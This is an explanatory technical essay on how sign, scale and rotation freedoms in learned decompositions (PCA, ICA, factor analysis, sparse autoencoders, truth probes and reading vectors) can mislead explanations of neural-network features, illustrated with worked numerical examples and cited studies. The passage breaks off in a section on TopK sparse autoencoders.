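# Arbitrary sign, scale and rotation in learned decompositions, and the feature explanations they distort

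## What a decomposition leaves undetermined

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and the people who build a network usually cannot say what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose a description of what each part does, and then test the description.

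A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, so instead of treating neurons as the parts of a network, researchers use methods that learn a different set of parts from its activity or weights. These parts have many names, including features, latents, directions and subcomponents, and "component" here means any of them. An explainer, who may be a person or another language model, then describes what each component is for. A good description might help an engineer monitor a component associated with dangerous behavior or edit it out of the network.

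A description of a component can be wrong even when the decomposition is good. Many methods leave a component's sign, scale or orientation undetermined, so two different sets of numbers can describe the same thing. Training produces one of them largely by chance, and an explainer who treats a minus sign as meaningful may be interpreting an arbitrary result.

### Activations, directions and logits

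Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. The values that these internal vectors take on a given input are activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer "reads" from the stream through a linear projection and "writes" by adding its result back in. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit, and raising it relative to the other logits makes the token more likely to come next. Leaving aside a normalization step, the logit is the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for that token, its unembedding direction.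 (To take a dot product, multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)

Because everything in the stream adds up, it is natural to try writing an activation vector h as a sum:

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each w is a write direction, a vector that is the same for every input. Each a is a coefficient, a number that measures how much of the component is present in a given input. Many papers call a the component's activation. The product aw is the component's contribution on that input. Many methods compute a as the dot product of the input x with another fixed vector, the read direction r, so that a = r · x. A sparse autoencoder, currently the best-known of these methods, is a small network that rebuilds x from a few components at a time. It passes r · x through a nonlinear step that sets most coefficients to zero.

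The same idea works on weights. A weight matrix M is the table of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input, and it too can be a sum:

M ≈ w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + … + wₙrₙᵀ

Each term wrᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of w times the j-th number of r. This matrix has rank one, so its output is a multiple of w for any input x, because (wrᵀ)x = (r · x)w. As before, r · x is the coefficient and (r · x)w is the contribution. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 24 main weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. About 10,000 stayed in use after training, and the model needed only about 205 of them at a typical token.

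*Beyond Components* (2025) does something similar for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, to express each head's output as a set of fixed directions with coefficients that depend on the input. Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the tokens it points toward. In a pronoun-choice task, some directions favored gendered pronouns. The paper rightly prints those tokens beside the average coefficient on "he" prompts and on "she" prompts, since neither the tokens nor the coefficients mean much alone.

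### Gauge freedom

A gauge freedom is a change to a decomposition's numbers that doesn't change anything the decomposition reconstructs. The term comes from physics, where Hermann Weyl coined "gauge invariance" in 1919 from a German word for the standard scale of a measuring device, according to *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019). The simplest example is the origin of a coordinate system, which a physicist can put anywhere without changing the physical world.

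Biologists run into the same problem. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of writing a model of how strongly a bacterial protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The parameter for a given DNA letter at a given position differed among the three, but every prediction stayed the same, as did the difference between two letters' parameters at the same position. That difference is gauge-invariant, meaning that no gauge freedom can change it. They conclude that a single parameter, which is not gauge-invariant, has little biological meaning in isolation until somebody adds a constraint that picks out one version.

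For components of neural networks there are three basic cases.

Flipping the signs of both a component's read direction r and its write direction w leaves its output unchanged. On input x, the component contributes (r · x)w. Flipping both signs changes the coefficient to −(r · x) and the write direction to −w, so their product is still (r · x)w. Each component can be flipped independently, so p components have 2ᵖ equally good sign patterns, or 1,024 for ten components. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives this count for dictionary learning, an older signal-processing method related to the sparse autoencoder.

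**Rescaling.** Multiplying the read direction by a positive number c and dividing the write direction by c makes every coefficient c times as large but leaves every contribution unchanged, since (c r · x)(w/c) = (r · x)w. Trained transformers have this freedom even before they are decomposed. An attention head computes how much weight to give each token from dot products between vectors called queries and keys. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) multiplies a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c, which leaves the dot products unchanged. The gradients (the derivatives of the model's error with respect to its weights) do change, growing for one set of weights and shrinking for the other. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore differ between two copies of the same function.

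**Mixing.** Put the write directions of several components side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and stack their read directions as the rows of a matrix B. Their joint effect is the product AB. For any invertible matrix S,

(AS)(S⁻¹B) = AB

so S can blend the write directions in almost any way, provided that S⁻¹ undoes the blending on the other side. Suppose two components write along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients 3 and 1 on some input. The total is (3, 1). Now use the write directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) with coefficients 2 and 1. The total is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1) again. This works on every input, since coefficients p and q simply become (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2. But the individual contributions are no longer what they were, and an explainer would have two different components to describe. Flipping and rescaling are the special cases in which S has nonzero entries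 only on its diagonal.

Mixing occurs in attention heads, which pass information through a value matrix and then an output matrix. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that any invertible matrix S can be inserted between the two, along with its inverse, without changing the head's output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the two matrices is identifiable from what the head does. An individual direction in the space between them therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

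Reordering the components is a fourth freedom, but it is harmless because each description moves with its component. Mathematicians often set order and scale aside together. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a decomposition "essentially unique" if every alternative differs from it only by permutation and scaling. This standard is sensible for recovering the right set of lines through the space, but less suitable for supporting a description such as "large positive values mean French cities", because scaling can change both the size and the sign of the values.

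Which freedoms remain depends on the method. If a method fixes the length of every write direction, as *Dictionary Identification* (2009) does, the scale is determined but the order and signs are not. Requiring nonnegative coefficients also determines the signs. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaces each activation vector with an unweighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. Each vector on the list is either included or left out, so there is no coefficient to flip or rescale.

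Training also doesn't necessarily choose at random among equivalent options. The residual stream should have no special coordinates, since one can rotate it and rotate every matrix that touches it to match. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a transformer whose normalization step treats all directions alike. A random rotation barely changed the model's error, yet before the rotation, a few coordinates held extreme values far more often than chance would allow. They think the most likely cause is Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A gauge-dependent number can therefore carry information about how training went, but on its own it doesn't show what the network does, because a network with a different number in that place can behave identically.

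### A worked example: does the component suppress "Paris"?

Suppose that on the prompt "The capital of France is" a component has a coefficient of −4, and that the dot product of its write direction with the unembedding direction of "Paris" is −0.5. Its direct effect on the "Paris" logit is

(−4) × (−0.5) = +2

A coefficient of −4 and a dot product of −0.5 multiply to give an effect of +2. Flipping both signs gives +4 and +0.5, and the effect is still +2. Multiplying the original coefficient by ten and dividing the dot product by ten gives −40 and −0.05, and again the effect is +2.

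In both versions, the component raises the "Paris" logit by 2, and ablating it (setting its contribution to zero) would lower the logit by 2. The word "suppresses" is therefore wrong in both. But an explainer who looks only at the write direction in the original version will find "Paris" among the tokens it points away from, and may well write "suppresses Paris". Another who sees only the −4 may write that something has inhibited the component. After the flip, both explainers would write the reverse.

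The same component can still suppress "Paris" on other prompts. Where the original coefficient is +3, the component contributes 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 to the logit, and the flipped version contributes the same amount, (−3) × 0.5 = −1.5. Suppression is therefore a property of a contribution on a given input, relative to a baseline. Suppose the original coefficient averages −6 over prompts about France, for an average contribution of +3. At −4, the component raises the "Paris" logit by 2 compared with its absence, but lowers it by 1 compared with its own average. Both comparisons survive the flip, but the word "suppresses" alone doesn't identify the baseline.

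### Which quantities survive

| Quantity | Flip both signs | Rescale by c > 0 | Mix components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all contributions | same | same | same |
| Contribution of one component | same | same | changes |
| Outer product wrᵀ of one component | same | same | changes |
| Effect of ablating one component | same | same | changes |
| Sign of a coefficient alone | reverses | same | can change |
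| Raw magnitude of a coefficient | same | changes | changes |
| Top tokens of a write direction alone | become the bottom tokens | same | change |

If a method rules out mixing, only the first four rows are gauge-invariant. If it allows mixing, only the group of components as a whole is safe to describe. For example, ablating the whole group has the same effect whichever mixture the method returned.

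Some gauge-dependent numbers are easy to repair. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply r · x by the length of w before they compare subcomponents. This product doesn't change under rescaling, though its sign still reverses under a flip. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) measures how strongly a word's internal vector lines up with a head's singular vectors, and takes absolute values because singular vectors are "intrinsically unoriented". But an absolute value also discards the contrast between inputs on opposite sides of zero. That contrast is real because a flip reverses every coefficient of a component at once, so inputs with opposite signs still have opposite signs afterwards.

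### Differences between training runs

Gauge freedom is easy to confuse with variation between training runs. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different components if their starting weights come from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, distinguish this from shuffling the latents (hidden units) of one trained autoencoder, which only reorders the features and leaves the function unchanged. Retraining from a new seed changes the features themselves. They paired up the latents of two such runs and counted a pair as shared when both its read vectors and its write vectors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 32,000 latents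 on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

Flipping, rescaling or reordering the latents cannot turn one of those runs into the other. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. Many of the latents found in only one run were quite interpretable, so an explainer could describe both runs correctly and still produce two different lists of features.

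In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The features in that smaller group still spanned much the same subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often choose different axes within a shared region. This closely resembles mixing and may have a similar cause, but it isn't strictly a gauge freedom, because the autoencoder's nonlinear step doesn't preserve an arbitrary S, and the different solutions reconstruct similar activations rather than identical ones.

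The distinction matters in practice because arithmetic alone can remove a gauge difference, while detecting seed dependence requires retraining. Anyone comparing runs of a method with free signs has to account for the gauge first. Otherwise, a matching rule that requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 would count two copies of a component that differ only by a sign flip as unrelated, because their write directions have a cosine similarity of −1.

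## Principal and independent components: which freedoms remain

Statisticians worked out long ago which properties of the components are arbitrary in principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Interpretability researchers now run both methods on language model activations, so these results apply there too.

### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. Collect activation vectors x from many inputs and subtract their average, so that their mean is zero. The covariance matrix is then Σ = E[xxᵀ], where E stands for the average over inputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For a vector v of length 1, the variance of the coefficient v · x is

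E[(v · x)²] = vᵀΣv

The first principal direction is the unit vector that makes this number as large as possible. At the maximum, the gradient of vᵀΣv has to be parallel to the gradient of the constraint vᵀv = 1, which gives

Σv = λv

So v is an eigenvector of Σ, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The second direction solves the same problem among vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. This always works because Σ is symmetric, and by the spectral theorem, which *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* cites for this purpose, a symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each v is both the read direction and the write direction of its component:

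x = (v₁ · x)v₁ + (v₂ · x)v₂ + … + (v_d · x)v_d

PCA fixes the scale of each direction by giving it unit length and fixes the order by sorting on variance, but it leaves the sign free, because Σ(−v) = λ(−v) whenever Σv = λv. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) writes each direction as ±U and calls the choice of sign an arbitrary labeling that gets little attention because it is irrelevant in most applications. *Principal Component Analysis* (2018), a tutorial, shows four equally correct scatterplots of the same iris flower data, one for each way of orienting the two axes. The sign does matter when someone describes a component by what its high values mean, because flipping the sign turns high values into low ones.

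As a two-dimensional example, let Σ have rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1. The input (3, 1) has coefficients of about 2.83 and 1.41, and the corresponding contributions, (2, 2) and (1, −1), add up to (3, 1). Replacing v₁ with −v₁ changes the first coefficient to about −2.83 but leaves its contribution at (2, 2).

Now let Σ have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Every direction has variance 5, so every unit vector is an eigenvector. More generally, if v₁ and v₂ share the eigenvalue λ, then

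Σ(αv₁ + βv₂) = λ(αv₁ + βv₂)

and any perpendicular pair in their plane will do. Using the coordinate axes, the input (3, 1) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 1). Using the diagonals, it splits into (2, 2) and (1, −1) as before. Both are valid principal component analyses of the same data. This is the mixing freedom, restricted to rotations within the tied subspace.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause a related problem. If a covariance matrix has a and b on the diagonal and c off it, its principal axes are tilted from the coordinate axes by an angle θ, where

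tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b)

Suppose the true variances are 9 and 1, the true c is zero, and a researcher draws 1,000 points from a Gaussian distribution. The estimated c will typically be off by about 0.095, which tilts the axes by less than one degree. If the true variances are instead 5.1 and 5.0, the typical error is 0.16 and the tilt is about 36 degrees, in a direction that depends on the sign of the error. Two researchers sampling the same population could easily report first axes some 70 degrees apart.

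When two eigenvalues are nearly tied, their principal axes can rotate from one sample to the next. This isn't strictly a gauge freedom, because each sample fixes its own axes up to sign. It is closer to the differences between training runs. If the other eigenvalues are well separated from the pair, the plane spanned by the two axes will be stable even though the axes themselves are not, so the plane is safer to describe.

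### Rotation in factor analysis

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for test scores, has this problem by default. It models the data as x = Λf plus noise, where the entries of f are hidden factors and the columns of the loading matrix Λ are their write directions. The usual convention makes the factors uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1, so their variances are all tied. Any orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) can therefore mix them, because the new factors Rf are also uncorrelated with variance 1. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) points out that Λ is unidentifiable even without noise. More data of the same kind won't help, because the covariance matrix of x is the same for every R.

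To choose axes, analysts add a criterion. The best known, varimax, looks for the rotation that makes the squared entries within each column vary as much as possible. The criterion is high when a column has a few large entries and many near zero, so it favors factors that involve few variables or, if applied to the coefficients, are active on few inputs. Because it uses squares, flipping a column's sign doesn't change its value.

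Researchers long disputed whether this rotation finds anything real or just makes the table easier to read. Rohe and Zeng (2020) proved in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that PCA followed by varimax recovers the true factors under certain assumptions, chiefly that the factors are leptokurtic, meaning they have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The usual measure is kurtosis, E[s⁴]/(E[s²])² for a variable s with mean zero, which is 3 for a Gaussian. *Optimal vintage factor analysis* gives a sufficient condition for a factor to be leptokurtic, which is that it is exactly zero on more than five-sixths of inputs.

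So the extra information comes from the shape of the distribution, and there has to be enough of it. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sample size that is sufficient for finding the rotation. One of its terms grows as 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis, so reducing the excess kurtosis from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that term by 100. The bound may not be tight, but nearly Gaussian factors will still be hard to separate, however carefully one rotates them.

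### Independent component analysis

ICA begins from a model of how the data arose:

x = As

The entries of s are hidden sources, and the columns of A, the mixing matrix, are their write directions. In the standard example, several people talk in a room with an equal number of microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, lists three conditions for estimating both A and s from the observed x alone: the sources are statistically independent, they are not Gaussian, and A is square and invertible.

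Most algorithms work in two steps. The first is whitening, a linear transformation z = Vx that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. (Dividing each principal component's coefficient by its standard deviation is one way to do it.) If the sources also have variance 1, then z = VAs, and

I = E[zzᵀ] = (VA) E[ssᵀ] (VA)ᵀ = (VA)(VA)ᵀ

so VA must be orthogonal. Whitening has reduced the unknown from an arbitrary invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection. It can't go further, because any rotation of white data is also white.

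The second step finds the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible, because sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, by the central limit theorem. Hyvärinen's small example shows what this step adds. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Their two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is −1 the second has to be 0. Rotating the points by 45 degrees makes them the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes. Each coordinate is then about 0.71 or −0.71, and the two are independent. PCA can't distinguish between the two orientations, since the variances are equal in both, but ICA selects the second.

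The same four points also show that the choice of axes depends on the criterion. Each coordinate has a kurtosis of 2 in the original orientation and 1 in the square. A varimax-type rule that favors high kurtosis would therefore keep the original axes, while ICA selects the square's axes because their kurtosis is furthest from the Gaussian value of 3. This doesn't contradict varimax's guarantee, which requires a kurtosis above 3, a value these data don't reach in any orientation.

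The second step fails when the sources are Gaussian. The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 depends only on the length of s, so every rotation of s has the same distribution, as *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* explains. A single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones can still be recovered, because finding all the others leaves only one direction for it. Pierre Comon's 1994 identifiability theorem therefore allows at most one Gaussian source, and *Towards interpretable Cryo-EM* repeats this limit when applying ICA to images of molecules.

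Comon's theorem leaves the order, scale and sign of the sources undetermined. Requiring each source to have variance 1 settles the scale but leaves the sign free. A lopsided distribution doesn't determine the sign either, but it allows a convention, such as always pointing the longer tail in the positive direction.

| Method | Sign | Order | Scale | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, all variances different | free | set by variance | set by unit length | determined |
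| PCA, some variances equal | free | free within the tie | set by unit length | free within the tied subspace |
| Factor analysis without a rotation criterion | free | free | set by unit variance | free |
| Varimax, leptokurtic independent factors | free | free | set by unit variance | determined |
| ICA, at most one Gaussian source | free | free | set by unit variance | determined |
| ICA, several Gaussian sources | free | free | set by unit variance | free among the Gaussian sources |

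"Determined" here means determined given unlimited data and a perfect search. Hyvärinen warns that in practice most ICA algorithms start from a random point and improve the solution step by step, so they can get stuck at a poor one. He recommends rerunning them from many starting points, or on separate datasets, and trusting the components that recur. He puts less weight on testing whether the components are independent, because ICA often finds a good decomposition even when they are far from independent.

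### ICA on word embeddings and hidden activations

An embedding is a vector that represents a word or an image. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings trained on about 17 million tokens of English. Many of the resulting axes had an obvious theme. "Ferrari", for instance, had large coefficients on an axis for cars and on another for Italian things. ICA leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary, so they flipped the axes with negative skewness to make it positive.

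The coherence of each axis was measured by adding an intruder word from elsewhere to the axis's top five words. The score is higher when the intruder stands out more. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26, PCA 1.13, and ZCA, another form of whitening, 1.04. All four are rotations of the same whitened data, so the distances and dot products between words are identical in all of them. Only the choice of axes differs, and it considerably affects how easy the components are to describe.

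A second experiment tested whether the axes come from the data or from the coordinates used to represent it. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for English and five other European languages, matched the axes across languages, and checked how often an English word's nearest neighbor was its translation. On one set of embeddings, ICA scored 43.27% and PCA 2.13%. They then multiplied each language's embeddings by a different random matrix, which rotated and rescaled them. ICA's score barely changed, to 43.31%, while the score for an orthogonal mapping fitted to known translation pairs fell from 78.41% to 20.19%.

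The theory predicts this. If Q is any invertible matrix, then Qx = (QA)s, which has the same sources but a different mixing matrix. The original choice of coordinates therefore doesn't affect the coefficients of a successful ICA, except in their sign and order. ICA still translates poorly. On a second set of embeddings, not aligned across languages beforehand, it scored 19.48%, compared with 84.72% for a least-squares mapping trained on translations. But ICA's score is far above PCA's 0.92%, which suggests that a fair number of the ICA axes recur across languages.

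For some years ICA had a poor reputation for analyzing language models' activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that early comparisons found ICA's components no more interpretable than sparse autoencoders' features. It also gives reasons to doubt ICA's assumptions, because a network may well represent more features than it has dimensions, which is the most standard ICA can find, and those features may not be independent.

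Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that the software caused part of the trouble. They fitted ICA to a million activations from each layer of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. On raw GPT-2 activations, the usual algorithm converged in only two of 12 layers. Rescaling every activation vector to length 1 beforehand raised this to eight, and also accepting layers in which 95% of the components had converged raised it to ten. However, rescaling removes information about the original vector's length from the coefficients.

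In line with the theory, Liu and Han call the directions "identifiable only up to sign" and label each side of a component separately. One GPT-2 component has a coefficient of about −22 on the word "after", and about −1 when "when" replaces it in the same sentence. Another has a coefficient of about +21 in a sentence of video-game advice and close to zero in a similar sentence about a dinner party. A different run could have returned the opposite signs, so the first component is as much a detector for "after" as the second is for gaming talk, and neither suppresses anything.

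The audit covered 50 components drawn at random from each model, and experts were asked to label the side with the strongest example. Of these 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 and judged 121 of the labels supported, six partly supported and none wrong. This is good evidence that the dominant side of a typical component can be described, but it provides little evidence about the other side, which the audit left out.

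For their quantitative tests, Liu and Han split each coefficient s into two nonnegative numbers, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so that a sign flip only swaps the two. They did the same for PCA, so arbitrary signs don't affect the comparison between the methods. When a simple classifier had to recognize a concept from a few of these numbers, ICA did better than PCA on all three models and was competitive with public sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now describes ICA and sparse autoencoders as comparable. ICA still can't supply the tens of thousands of components that a large autoencoder does, and Liu and Han present it as a first look that takes little compute.

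### When only labels can say which end is which

PCA and ICA leave the sign of every component arbitrary. This matters more when researchers want only one direction, for a concept such as truth or honesty, because a lie detector with the wrong sign classifies lies as truths.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read off what a model knows without relying on human labels or on the model's own answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average of each group, which removes most of the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation vector φ into a probability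 of being true:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" versions, the probe minimizes the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Nothing in this formula identifies truth as opposed to falsehood. Since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), replacing θ and b with −θ and −b turns every p into 1 − p. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 becomes a pair with 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 both times. (If the two don't add up to exactly 1, the losses can differ a little, but the difference favors whichever probe gives lower probabilities overall, which has nothing to do with truth.)

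Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. For each test set, they scored the probe under both labelings and reported the better score. On a test set of 400 questions, random guessing would score about 52% on average under that rule instead of 50%, so the advantage is small. They also suggest a way to identify the false cluster without labels. If two statements land in different clusters, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The cluster where this combined statement lands is the false one. The method requires a model that represents "and" properly, and they present it as possible in principle.

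CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on labels. The top principal component of the same kind of data did almost as well as CCS, at 70.1%. The models, such as T5 and GPT-J, are now several generations old.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that CCS finds knowledge in particular. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) relays the suggestion that the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that the consistency term may not matter much. This fits the result for the principal component. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that the next most prominent one needn't be knowledge.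 This is a worse problem than the arbitrary sign, because using a few labels to choose the sign only helps if the direction represents truth.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS probes on 16 models treat paired harmful and safe statements as opposites. Some pairs differed only by the word "not". In a control, replacing "not" with a meaningless string worsened the scores for models that had separated the pairs well, which suggests that their probes had responded to the negation.

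Sadiekh and colleagues call a model "safe-aligned" if the probe scores safe statements high and harmful ones low, and "harm-aligned" if the pattern is reversed. But flipping the probe's sign turns one pattern into the other. The flip doesn't change their measure of consistency, because that measure multiplies two signs that both reverse. It doesn't change their measure of contradiction either, provided that each pair of "Yes" and "No" probabilities adds up to 1. The two measures can therefore show that a model separates harmful from safe statements, but determining which group it represents as true requires an independently oriented probe.

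PCA leads to the same difficulty in representation engineering, which studies and steers whole directions in a model's activations. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) show a model pairs of texts that differ in some concept, subtract one activation vector from the other within each pair, and take the first principal component of the differences. They call this component a reading vector, and its dot product with a new activation is the score for the concept. For functions such as honesty, they reverse every other difference before running PCA. PCA subtracts the mean, so if all the differences pointed from dishonest to honest, much of the honesty signal would be subtracted too. But after the reversal, half the differences point each way, so the data no longer indicate which end of the component is honest.

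Labels have to supply the sign. Zou and colleagues multiply the vector by 1 or −1 according to how its scores line up with binary labels. They tested a truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. In one version, they used 50 question-and-answer examples to find candidate vectors and 25 more to choose the sign and the best layer. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, this version's accuracy was 56.8%, and two other sources of examples gave about 61%. The standard way of scoring the models' answers gave 32.3%. The paper fairly describes the extraction of the direction as unsupervised, but the complete procedure uses labels to choose the layer as well as the sign.

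Choosing the sign reliably takes more labels when the direction separates the classes poorly. If a direction separates two classes with 80% accuracy, a majority vote over 25 labeled examples picks the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it does so about 15% of the time, so a weak direction can end up backwards even after someone uses labels to orient it. Zou and colleagues also report that a small fraction of runs on other benchmarks did much worse than average, but they attribute this to superficial features of the examples that the first principal component picked up.

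Later users of the method have kept the orienting step. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for a direction from slow to fast thinking by taking the difference within each of about 4,000 pairs of responses, half in each order. The paper notes that the resulting component "lacks a well-defined direction", and multiplies it by −1 if the slow-to-fast differences have a negative average score. It then uses another 2,000 pairs to check that the component separates the two orders.

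Whether a wrong sign does any damage depends on what one does with the vector. Zou and colleagues describe three ways to change an activation h with a reading vector v:

- adding the vector, h + v
- strengthening whatever is already there, h + sign(h · v)v
- removing the direction, h − (h · v)v/‖v‖²

Flipping the sign of v turns the first, h + v, into h − v, so an attempt to make a model more honest would push it the other way. The second and third don't change, because v appears twice in each and the two minus signs cancel. Removing a direction can therefore show that the model relies on it, but the result will be the same whichever end of the direction is labeled "honest".

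## Scale in sparse autoencoders: what the size of an activation means

The coefficients of a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, which fixes the sign of each latent. The scale is harder to interpret, because whether a coefficient of 50 is large depends on the latent, the training method and the units of the activations.

### Rescaling a latent

For an activation vector x, latent i has the coefficient

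aᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ · (x − b₀) + bᵢ)

and the autoencoder rebuilds x as

x̂ = b₀ + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The read direction rᵢ is a row of the encoder matrix, and the write direction wᵢ is a column of the decoder matrix. Each latent has a bias bᵢ. The encoder also subtracts a shared vector b₀, which the decoder adds back. The input to the ReLU is the latent's pre-activation.

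A component can still be rescaled when the encoder uses a ReLU, as long as its bias changes too. Multiplying rᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number c changes the coefficient from aᵢ to c aᵢ, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Dividing wᵢ by c then keeps the contribution aᵢwᵢ the same. The set of active latents doesn't change either, and each latent can have its own c.

Training has to keep most coefficients at zero, and the usual way to do this is to minimize

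‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. It stands in for the number of active latents (the L0 norm), which has no useful gradient. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that training can make this penalty as small as it likes by scaling down the encoder and scaling up the decoder. Here is one latent on one input, with λ = 0.2:

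| | Original | Rescaled with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| r · (x − b₀) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.1 |
| Coefficient | 5 | 0.5 |
| Length of write direction | 1 | 10 |
| Length of contribution | 5 | 5 |
| L1 penalty | 1 | 0.1 |

With c = 0.01 the penalty would be 0.01. A smaller c always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum, and the penalty eventually stops making the code sparse.

One remedy is to require every write direction to have length 1, which leaves c = 1 as the only choice. The other is to change the penalty to

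λ(a₁‖w₁‖ + a₂‖w₂‖ + … + aₙ‖wₙ‖)

Rescaling doesn't change these products. In the table, the product is 5 in both columns. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues call the penalty on these products the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), and credit it to Tom Conerly and colleagues.

The unit-length rule and the invariant penalty have the same best achievable loss, because the product aᵢ‖wᵢ‖ is the coefficient the latent would have if its write direction were rescaled to length 1. But the unit-length rule fixes the scale of the finished autoencoder, while the invariant penalty leaves it free. Anyone using an autoencoder trained with the invariant penalty should therefore check the decoder norms before interpreting the size of a coefficient.

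### When selection depends on scale

Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. They train on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty that the autoencoder could lower by shrinking its activations.

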